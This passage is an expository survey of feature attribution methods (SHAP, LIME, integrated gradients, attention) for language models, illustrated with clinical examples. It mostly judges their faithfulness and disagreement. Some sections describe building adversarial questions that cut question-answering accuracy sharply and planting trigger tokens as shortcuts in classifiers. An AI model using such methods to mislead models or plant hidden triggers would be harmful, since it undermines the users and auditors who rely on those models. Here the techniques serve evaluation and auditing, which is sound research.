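The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption. Only experiments can show how often retrained models reverse their rankings, and the researchers report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties, which is feasible for a small classifier but unrealistic for a large chatbot. They also conclude that SHAP can't reliably support audits for proxy discrimination when inputs are correlated. This holds for claims about a training procedure in general, but an auditor can still correctly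 describe the one model a hospital uses, and a patient who challenges a decision is concerned only with that model.

### Equal scores from models that behave differently

The best-known negative result concerns a single trained model. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024, first released in 2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. They prove that, for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves.

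A model with one numerical input shows why. Scale a blood test so that the baseline is 0 and the patient's result is 1, and compare two models of risk:

- Model A: 0.10 + 0.40x
- Model B: 0.10 + 1.20x − 0.80x²

Both models give a risk of 0.10 at the baseline and 0.50 for the patient, so completeness forces the score to be 0.40 for each. If the result were slightly higher, at 1.1, model A's risk would rise to 0.54 and model B's would fall to 0.45. Anyone trying to infer the direction from the score sees 0.40 for both models. If they always answer "up", they are right about A and wrong about B. If they toss a coin, they are right half the time about each. No rule for reading the score can raise its success rate on one model without lowering it by the same amount on the other.

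The two models differ by 0.80x(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and so adds nothing to the score. Because SHAP and integrated gradients are linear in the model, a developer could add a term like this to a network with hundreds of inputs without changing the scores that either method returns. A class of models is rich if it allows such additions.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail at particular tasks. These methods still give perfect answers to some questions, including how much the output changed from the baseline. The theorem is often misquoted as a broader result. Caraker and colleagues report it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack either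 property, such as plain gradients, which would have given the right direction for both models above. It also assumes inputs that vary continuously, and the accompanying experiments used tables and images.

Words can't vary by a small amount, but a similar failure is easy to construct for them. Here are two models that read "no pain":

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
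| Risk with "no" | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Risk with "pain" | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Risk with both words | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP score for "no" | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| SHAP score for "pain" | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Effect of removing "pain" from the full note | −0.10 | +0.10 |

A doctor with exact SHAP scores for both models couldn't tell whether removing "pain" would raise or lower the risk. She could find out by running the model once on the shortened note.

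Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly on the inputs that bear on it. Their guarantee can require about 20,000 evaluations, which is expensive for a hospital that pays a vendor for each one. Many questions in a dispute need far fewer. For instance, changing a ward's name to see whether it affected the risk score takes one extra run per note.

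*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that an explanation of a single output allows no deductions about a complex model as a whole unless the developer also states that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. Without such a statement, saliency maps for past cases are compatible with almost any behaviour on a new one. A regulator could, in principle, require the statement and test it.

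### What the common form justifies

Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms a person prefers. This is true when the highlights aren't meant to answer a specific question. But if a doctor asks what the risk would be without the word "no", the correct answer is 0.70, and a method that implies a risk of 0.45 gives her the wrong answer.

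The proofs help explain why two saliency maps conflict by reducing the conflict to differences in the removal rule, the neighbourhood and the treatment of joint effects, all of which someone can look up. They give no general reason to prefer SHAP. Agreement between related methods is not independent confirmation, because a padding token that makes a sentence unlike those the model was trained on can mislead LIME and SHAP in the same way.

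## How often the methods disagree, and what practitioners do about it

The proofs explain how LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can give conflicting scores for the same output, but not how often this happens with real models or what people do about it. Researchers call such conflicts the disagreement problem, and how large it appears depends on how they measure it.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a patient's note reads "no chest pain but breathless", and two methods explain the risk score a model gives it. The ranks in brackets order the words by the size of their attribution scores, ignoring sign.

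| Word | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| "breathless" | +0.40 (1) | +0.35 (1) |
| "pain" | +0.30 (2) | −0.12 (3) |
| "chest" | +0.15 (3) | +0.05 (4) |
| "no" | −0.10 (4) | −0.30 (2) |
| "but" | +0.01 (5) | +0.02 (5) |

Here is how the common measures rate these two explanations:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of words that both methods put in the same order, 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
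| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n the number of words | 0.70 |
| Feature agreement | Words in both top threes, 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | Share of pairs in the same order minus share in the opposite order | 0.60 |
| Jaccard index | Words in both top threes, divided by words in either, 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Words in both top threes with the same sign, 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
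| Rank agreement | Words in both top threes at the same rank, 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Words in both top threes with the same sign and rank, 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

Depending on the measure, an author could report that these methods agree on 80% of comparisons or on a third of the top words. Some measures also give high values by chance. Two random lists of three words from a five-word note share 1.8 words on average, so chance alone gives a feature agreement of 0.60, and a score of 0.67 is only slightly better. The two rank correlations, by contrast, average zero for random rankings.

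Agreement also depends on how many top-ranked words are compared. *PLEX* (2025) compares LIME with a method that explains a classifier without altering the text. On an emotion-detection task, the two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. It then rose as the lists grew longer, which must eventually happen because two lists that contain every word are identical.

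### Disagreement in interviews and experiments

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the results disagreed. The sample is small and includes only regular users, so the 84% isn't an estimate for data scientists in general.

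In the interviews, most users said that explanations disagree when they have different top features, different signs or a different order of features. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared. One participant described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. The participant would have trusted the model given the first explanation and distrusted it given the second.

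Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six of the measures above, all except Kendall's tau and the Jaccard index. They then compared six methods on four datasets and, by their count, eight models. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Their text model, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads words in sequence), sorted news sentences into four topics with 91% accuracy. They explained its predictions for 7,600 sentences and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, because moving one word to the top of a list shifts the words below it and can break every match. Feature agreement, which ignores order, reached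 0.61 between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, compared with about 0.25 expected by chance.

Over whole sentences, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4. Krishna and colleagues used 500 samples for both because the scores changed little with more. But Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's rankings for BERT varied considerably between runs even with 2,000 samples, so some of the disagreement could be sampling noise.

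Disagreement varies too much across tables and images for a single figure to summarize it. The methods agreed more on records of criminal defendants, which had seven features each, than on text. They agreed less on loan applications, which had twenty features. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when they scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad when they scored single pixels.

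### How people choose between explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Asked which one they would rely on, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time when it was one of the options, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7% of the time.

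About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% reflected a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows which explanation was faithful to the model being explained.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, which one described as "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm". Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used tests of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues' figure of 86% who choose arbitrarily or don't know what to do is therefore 12 of these 14 people.

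Published comparisons can rely on intuition too. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often favoured the opening marker and punctuation. Kancharla recommended integrated gradients as the most reliable of the three, but judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

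### Lower agreement on transformers

Krishna and colleagues' text results come from an LSTM, whereas current language models are mostly transformers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Order in the Court*, training a bidirectional LSTM and the transformer DistilBERT on five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. They explained 500 texts from each dataset and used Kendall's tau to compare attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP.

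| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between methods other than attention | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So for DistilBERT, attention was no more of an outlier than the other methods. Tau counts every word in the text, including words that hardly matter and whose order may be close to random, so the methods could still agree more on the few words a reader would notice.

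The two approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP (which builds on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT), also disagreed with each other. The tau between them on DistilBERT ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets. A hospital that says only that it explained a decision "with SHAP" has therefore left out which approximation it used, and that choice could change the explanation.

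After Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper, researchers began judging attention by its correlation with other methods. Neely and colleagues object that a text may have several equally faithful rankings of its words. For instance, if two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no right answer about which word matters more. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a method is wrong. Two programs that scored words by their length would agree perfectly about every model, so high agreement isn't proof that a method is right.

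The 2021 paper recommends testing each method directly for the qualities an explanation should have. Its extended version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), advises practitioners to try several methods and have people check which explanations fit human intuition. The later advice is riskier for accountability because it selects explanations for plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

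### Two medical studies from 2026

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods: SHAP, LIME, masking one token at a time, the gradient multiplied by the input, and attention multiplied by its gradient. The methods were applied to a transformer with about 400 million parameters, which sorted medical abstracts into five categories without training on that task.

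The average Jaccard index for the top 20 tokens was 0.27. If each list had 20 distinct tokens, two lists would share eight or nine. SHAP and LIME averaged 0.31, but their agreement ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the abstract.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that the methods agree more when the model is more accurate. Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for the vague category "general pathological conditions", where the model recognised only 6% of abstracts, and highest, at 0.33, for cancers, where it recognised 86%. However, they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, and the model had classified all five correctly. The differences in agreement could therefore be due to the particular abstracts rather than the categories, and the study can't show whether disagreement would warn a doctor of a wrong answer.

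For the cancer abstract, the one word all five methods chose was "metastatic", which makes medical sense. For the abstract on the nervous system, it was "flap", a term from the surgery it described. The model may have relied on "flap", but a doctor would want to know why, and the agreement between methods doesn't explain it.

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, tried to produce one explanation from six methods. They trained ModernBERT, a recent BERT-family model, to recognise Alzheimer's disease from text versions of patient records in ADNI, an Alzheimer's research database. They then tested it on BrainLat, a Latin American dataset, without further training. The six methods, which included versions of integrated gradients and SHAP, scored the units of the model's last layer.

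A second network then learned to generate a combined explanation. Its training rewarded explanations that were close to a weighted average of the six, stable, and concentrated on a few features. The most stable version first used a sparse autoencoder to convert the model's internal activity into features meant to represent one concept each. For ADNI patients with Alzheimer's, this version scored 1.6 on a measure of how much explanations change when the input changes slightly, compared with 5.6 for one standard gradient method.

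The network had been trained to improve this measure, so the result shows that the training worked but doesn't establish that the explanations were faithful. Explanations that gave every patient the same scores would be perfectly stable. Stability was even higher, at 0.7, for BrainLat patients with Alzheimer's, although Mamalakis and colleagues report that the model, without retraining, was only 55% accurate on BrainLat, compared with 72% on ADNI. The main results also don't include agreement between pairs of methods, so they don't show how much the framework reduced the disagreement it was designed to address.

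### Averaging and consensus training

Averaging several runs of one method with different random seeds makes sense, because each run estimates the same quantity. Averaging different methods is harder to justify. For the invented note "no pain", averaging the scores from leaving out one word, LIME and SHAP gives −0.38 for "no" and +0.22 for "pain". Neither average is the effect of removing that word, and together they add up to −0.17, not the 0.10 that completeness requires. A doctor would have one explanation instead of three, but it wouldn't measure what any of the three methods measures.

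Another proposal changes the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty for disagreement during training:

training loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanations

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to agreement between two explanations. The researchers used the plain gradient and integrated gradients as the two explanations, and trained small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On housing data, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which were not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

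To check whether consensus training had made the explanations meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. LIME ranked at least one of these among the top five features for 11.8% of electricity records after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the explanations still rarely ranked useless inputs highly. The researchers didn't test the method on text or study whether people made better judgements with the new models.

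Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear, which could be a problem for language. The methods disagree about "no pain" because of the joint effect of −0.50 that represents the denial. If training removed that effect and changed nothing else, every method would give "no" a score of 0 and "pain" a score of +0.60, but the model would put the risk for a patient without pain at 0.70. A real training run would also penalise that error, but the example shows how agreement can improve while the model gets worse. Consensus training also produces a different model, so it can't settle a dispute about a decision the old one has already made.

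### Reporting the spread

Showing the range of scores keeps the disagreement visible. For "no pain", the three methods give "no" a score between −0.50 and −0.25 and "pain" a score between +0.10 and +0.35. A doctor could see that the methods agree on the direction of each word's effect but disagree about which effect is larger.

A range still needs a description of how each method worked. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that the methods explain the same output and score the same units of text, and then comparing their value functions. They regard disagreement as informative only if the methods also share a baseline, a path and a way of altering the text. Most of the comparisons above don't meet that condition, so their low figures partly reflect methods that measure different things. The range also depends on the choice of methods. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP are closely related,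 and a report that used only those two would probably look more certain than it should.

### When the party being questioned chooses the method

If a patient complained that a hospital's model gave no weight to the "no" in "no pain", the hospital could show LIME's scores, which rank "no" as the most important word. If another patient complained that the model gave no weight to "pain", the hospital could show SHAP's scores for the same words, which rank "pain" first. Both calculations are correct, so a tribunal that checked only the arithmetic would find no fault with either.

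The hospital can choose the settings as well as the method. With two methods, three ways of removing words and ten random seeds, it could produce 60 explanations of one output, and the patient may see only one. Krishna and colleagues studied people who were trying to understand models, not defend them, so their results don't show how often organisations choose explanations to suit themselves. But if experienced users choose by habit and intuition, a tribunal would struggle to show that a convenient choice broke any professional standard.

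A tribunal could reduce this freedom by requiring the hospital to record its method and settings before any complaint arises, and to disclose every explanation it generated. It could also let the patient's expert run other methods on the same version of the model, because the patient needs that access to produce a competing explanation rather than only question the hospital's.

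## Experiments on whether attributions match what the model does

Two attribution methods can agree on which words in a patient's note influenced a model's output, and both can be wrong. To test whether explanations match what the model does, researchers have rearranged attention weights, removed highlighted words, and trained models with known faults.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested classifiers built on LSTMs, which read words in sequence. An LSTM produces a vector for each word that also carries information from the surrounding words. The classifiers' single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries.

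If attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau to compare the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word. A range in the table means that the two classes had different averages.

| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leaving out one word, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
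|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or not | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Jain and Wallace explain the weak agreement by noting that an LSTM mixes the words before attention weighs them. The much higher figures in the last column support this explanation, because the simpler network there processes each word separately.

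Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights for each text a hundred times and recalculated the prediction each time, which often hardly changed it. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead, which would give a reader a different reason for almost the same prediction.

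Diabetes was an exception. When the model had recognised the disease, changing the attention weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words nearly settle the diagnosis. Attention was therefore most informative in cases where a doctor could easily find the evidence without it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand after training, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They had also changed them separately for each text, which makes it easy to keep the output the same. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

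Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether attention mattered. When they gave every word the same weight, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task. Altering weights that the classifier doesn't need can't show much about attention as an explanation. On a diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights did contribute there. They also retrained the classifiers with eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes, ordinary retraining produced very different weights, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights.

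Next, they trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words:

training loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

λ sets how strongly training rewards the copy for attention that differs from the original's. On film reviews, the copy was as accurate as the original, and its predictions differed by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. So properly trained models can reach nearly the same predictions with different attention maps, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had produced by hand.

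Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't improve its predictions. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
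| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copy trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than the ones the simple network learned for itself, and on three of the four tasks they were much better than the copy's. They evidently contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't establish which words produced a particular prediction. A weight could mark a word that usually matters for diabetes even if the LSTM relied on something else for this patient.

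Together, the two papers show that attention weights in LSTM classifiers aren't arbitrary, but that a heatmap can't establish that the highlighted words caused the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that their results should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, examined the vectors instead of the words. They calculated the mutual information between each vector and the output, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. In LSTMs with additive attention, which scores vectors with a small neural network, the highest weights tended to fall on the most informative vectors. This pattern broke down when the weights were close together. It was also less reliable with a version of scaled dot-product attention,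 the type used in transformers, which the study didn't test. The result doesn't justify highlighting the word "pain", since the vector at "pain" may be informative because it contains information from "no".

Transformers mix information between words in every layer and have many attention heads, so the LSTM results for and against attention as an explanation may not hold for them. Most later evidence on transformers comes from experiments that erase words from the input.

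### Erasing the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and measures for evaluating explanations, defined two scores that many later studies use:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the model's probability for the label it gave the full text. Suppose a model gives a 0.80 probability of "high risk" to the note "no chest pain but breathless", and an explanation highlights "breathless". Without that word the probability is 0.30, and with that word alone it is 0.75. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the words, and low sufficiency, because the words were enough. (The second name is confusing, since a lower score means the words were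 more sufficient.)

Attribution methods score every word, so evaluators must decide how many words count as highlighted. They usually repeat the calculation for several shares of the text, such as the top 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. Results from two studies are comparable only if both used the same shares.

The ranking rule matters as well. In the invented example, the probability of "low risk" is 0.80 for the full note "no pain", 0.90 for "no" alone and 0.30 for "pain" alone. SHAP's scores for "low risk" are +0.25 for "no" and −0.35 for "pain". An evaluator who highlights one word gets these results:

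| How the evaluator ranks SHAP's scores | Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size, ignoring sign | "pain" | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| By support for "low risk" | "no" | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The same correct SHAP values fail both tests in the first row and pass both in the second. A published finding that SHAP is unfaithful may therefore depend on whether the evaluator ignored the signs of the values.

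In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared gradient-based methods, LIME, a sampling version of Shapley values and leaving words out. They tested these methods on three kinds of network, including a transformer, and three text tasks. To measure faithfulness, they masked a growing share of the highest-scoring words and recorded how quickly performance fell. Gradient-based methods did best overall, but the overall ranking also counted other qualities, such as agreement with words that people had marked, so it doesn't measure faithfulness alone. The study predates the large text generators now in use, so its ranking is not a safe guide to them.

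### Why erasure can mislead

Erasure tests produce the same kind of unnatural text as LIME and SHAP. In Kim and colleagues' example, replacing a comma with a padding token lowered a classifier's confidence, so an erasure test would give a high score to an explanation that highlighted the comma. LIME or SHAP would also score well for detecting how the model reacts to padding, even though that reaction is a side effect of the test.

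Comparing the words each method selects with randomly chosen words removes part of the problem, since masking random words also disturbs the model. This comparison doesn't help if masking some words disturbs the model more than masking others for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

Mihaila lists two further objections. The first is that models often have several routes to the same output, so removing an important word may change nothing. For instance, erasing one of two mentions of a penicillin allergy could give a comprehensiveness score close to zero even if the model used both. The second is that evaluators don't independently know which words mattered, so they have no correct answer to check the test's results against.

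*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, argues like Hase and colleagues for training models on the same kinds of altered text used to explain them. This addresses the problem of unnatural texts but not that of repetition, because a model trained on masked text can still use the second mention of the allergy when the first is masked. A hospital buying a system could ask whether the vendor trained it on incomplete notes, and should give less weight to erasure results if not.

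### Recent results for transformers

Eggen and colleagues tested BERT classifiers in August 2025. Their most successful new method combines attention and gradients as Grad-SAM does, but uses only the attention weights that BERT's opening marker gives to each word, while Grad-SAM sums over the weights between all the words. The table shows comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency.

| Method | Film review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
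|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Attention from the marker | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
| Marker's attention with gradients | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

Attention alone beat random scores on all three tasks, so it carries some information about transformers too. Adding gradients brought it close to SHAP. On full reviews, attention with gradients did better than SHAP on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. This combined method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

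Eggen and colleagues present the new scores as Shapley values but acknowledge that the Shapley formula only rescales the scores they started with. The improvement comes from the gradients and from concentrating on the marker. The test also replaces words with mask tokens and ranks scores by size, so it has the weaknesses described above.

Mihaila's January 2026 study compared attributions with human markings instead of using erasure. On a task about grammatical mistakes, marking words at random had an F1 score of 0.387, while LIME scored 0.323, SHAP 0.330 and integrated gradients 0.342. All the other established methods also scored below random marking, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. Mihaila's trained network, ExpNet, scored 0.468.

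A low score here could mean that the methods misrepresented BERT, or that BERT detects grammatical mistakes from words that people wouldn't mark. Measuring agreement with people doesn't show which explanation is right. Mihaila considers such agreement a more principled standard for high-stakes uses, but an auditor looking for a fault needs to know when the model relies on different evidence than a person would. A method trained to resemble human markings could hide those differences.

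*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's internal parts, such as attention heads, by how much the model's performance on a task depends on them. The test leaves the top-ranked parts alone and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a different input, perhaps the same sentence with another name. This avoids mask tokens, because all the activity comes from real texts, but the model wouldn't produce a mixture of two texts' activity by itself.

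To learn its ranking, the method randomly chooses how many parts to keep at each training step, replaces the others, and adjusts the ranking so that the kept parts preserve the original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of the simplest kind of training, the expected scores match a version of integrated gradients. The comparison therefore measures roughly how much further training improves on that version.

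In September 2026, the new method averaged 5.6 on a public benchmark that covers four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, while the runner-up averaged 1.95. The score rises with the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative, and it can exceed 1 if the kept parts alone produce a stronger preference than the full model does. Arora and colleagues criticise the score for this and because it gives little information about small sets of parts. On their own measure, which gives higher scores to small sets that still produce the right answer, integrated gradients scored close to the new method and sometimes higher.

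Some of the advantage is unsurprising, since the method trains on nearly the same goal that the benchmark measures. It also ranks parts for a whole task instead of explaining one output, and those parts usually have no meaning for a doctor. A developer might use the ranking to find where a model handles medication names, but it wouldn't show a patient which sentence in their record led to a refusal.

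Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on internal features of GPT-2 Small in October 2026. A sparse autoencoder had converted the activity in one layer into 32,768 features. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a small classifier to predict from the features whether a film review sentence is positive.
2. Use SHAP to score each feature's contribution to that classifier's output.
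3. Strengthen one feature at a time inside GPT-2, and measure how this shifts its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.
4. Compare the scores with the measured effects across 116 features.

They did this with a linear classifier and with a small neural network. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP: size of score and size of effect | 0.26 | 0.28 |
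| SHAP: signed score and direction of effect | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients: size | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients: direction | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The correlations for size were modest but statistically reliable. Neither method showed a reliable relationship with direction. Yet for the neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. An auditor who took that agreement as confirmation would have been misled about what the features did in GPT-2.

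These scores were averages over many sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than the averaged scores did. For the linear classifier, the correlation was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. Averaging can evidently destroy information about direction, but a correlation of 0.14 is too weak to make the sign of a single score reliable.

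The experiment may underrate SHAP, because SHAP explained the small classifiers while the test measured GPT-2's choice of words. The classifiers were right about only three-quarters of the sentences, so a SHAP score could be perfectly faithful to a classifier and still predict GPT-2's behaviour badly. The result is stronger evidence against explaining a language model through a simpler stand-in than against applying SHAP directly to, say, a hospital's risk model. It also comes from one small, old model and one task.

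### Finding faults in question-answering models

Attributions that are only partly faithful can still be useful to a developer if someone checks what they suggest. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to models that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. It found that important words in the questions often received very low scores, and checked what this suggested about the models.

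Mudrakarta and colleagues asked a model that answers questions about images how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. The model correctly answered "very", but the word "symmetrical" received little attribution. The researchers therefore replaced it with "spherical", and the model still answered "very".

The researchers used such gaps to write questions that would make the models fail. Their most effective changes to the questions lowered the image model's accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, and the table model's from 33.5% to 3.3%. Attributions also helped them improve an existing technique for misleading models that answer questions about passages.

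The accuracy figures come from the models' answers to altered questions, so they would be valid even if integrated gradients were often wrong. The attributions were needed only to find words worth changing. Current models are far more capable than those of 2018, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot ignores part of a question today. But anyone with access to a model's gradients can still use the procedure. If an attribution gives "pregnant" almost no weight in a question about a drug, a developer can remove the word from many such questions and count how often the advice stays the same.

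### Planting a shortcut

A successful search for a fault doesn't show how many faults the method missed. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, dealt with this by creating the faults themselves:

1. Insert special tokens into some of the training texts so that they determine the label.
2. Train a classifier on these texts together with unaltered ones.
3. Check on new texts that the classifier follows the tokens.
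4. Count how often each attribution method ranks the tokens at the top.

The third step gives an independent reason to believe that certain words mattered, which an erasure test does not. A hospital could do something similar by adding an invented ward code to the notes of high-risk patients and training a copy of its model on those notes. If the copy predicts high risk whenever the code appears, a faithful explanation should highlight the code.

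Bastings and colleagues tested LSTMs and BERT on shortcuts that consisted of a single token and on others that depended on a combination, such as two tokens in a particular order. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. The results depended heavily on a seemingly minor setting, which is how the software reduces the many numbers in each token's gradient to one. Taking the length of the gradient vector worked well for BERT, but multiplying the gradient by the embedding and adding up the products often did not.

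The best method varied with the model and the shortcut, so Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. Planted tokens are probably easier to find than real faults, which may involve common words with legitimate uses. A method that finds an invented ward code therefore still needs testing on subtler faults, and there is little reason for confidence in one that misses it.

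Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect. They added a positive or negative clause to 100 neutral sentences and deleted the only emotional word from 100 others. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the internal features that had changed above those that hadn't. It did so about 79% of the time for added clauses and 52% of the time for deleted words, where guessing would give 50%.

GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, more often than for the additions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so that none stands out. Omissions are also hard to show by highlighting text, because there is no word to highlight. If someone left a patient's allergy out of the record, a saliency map of the remaining words could still look reasonable.

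### Faults that nobody suspects

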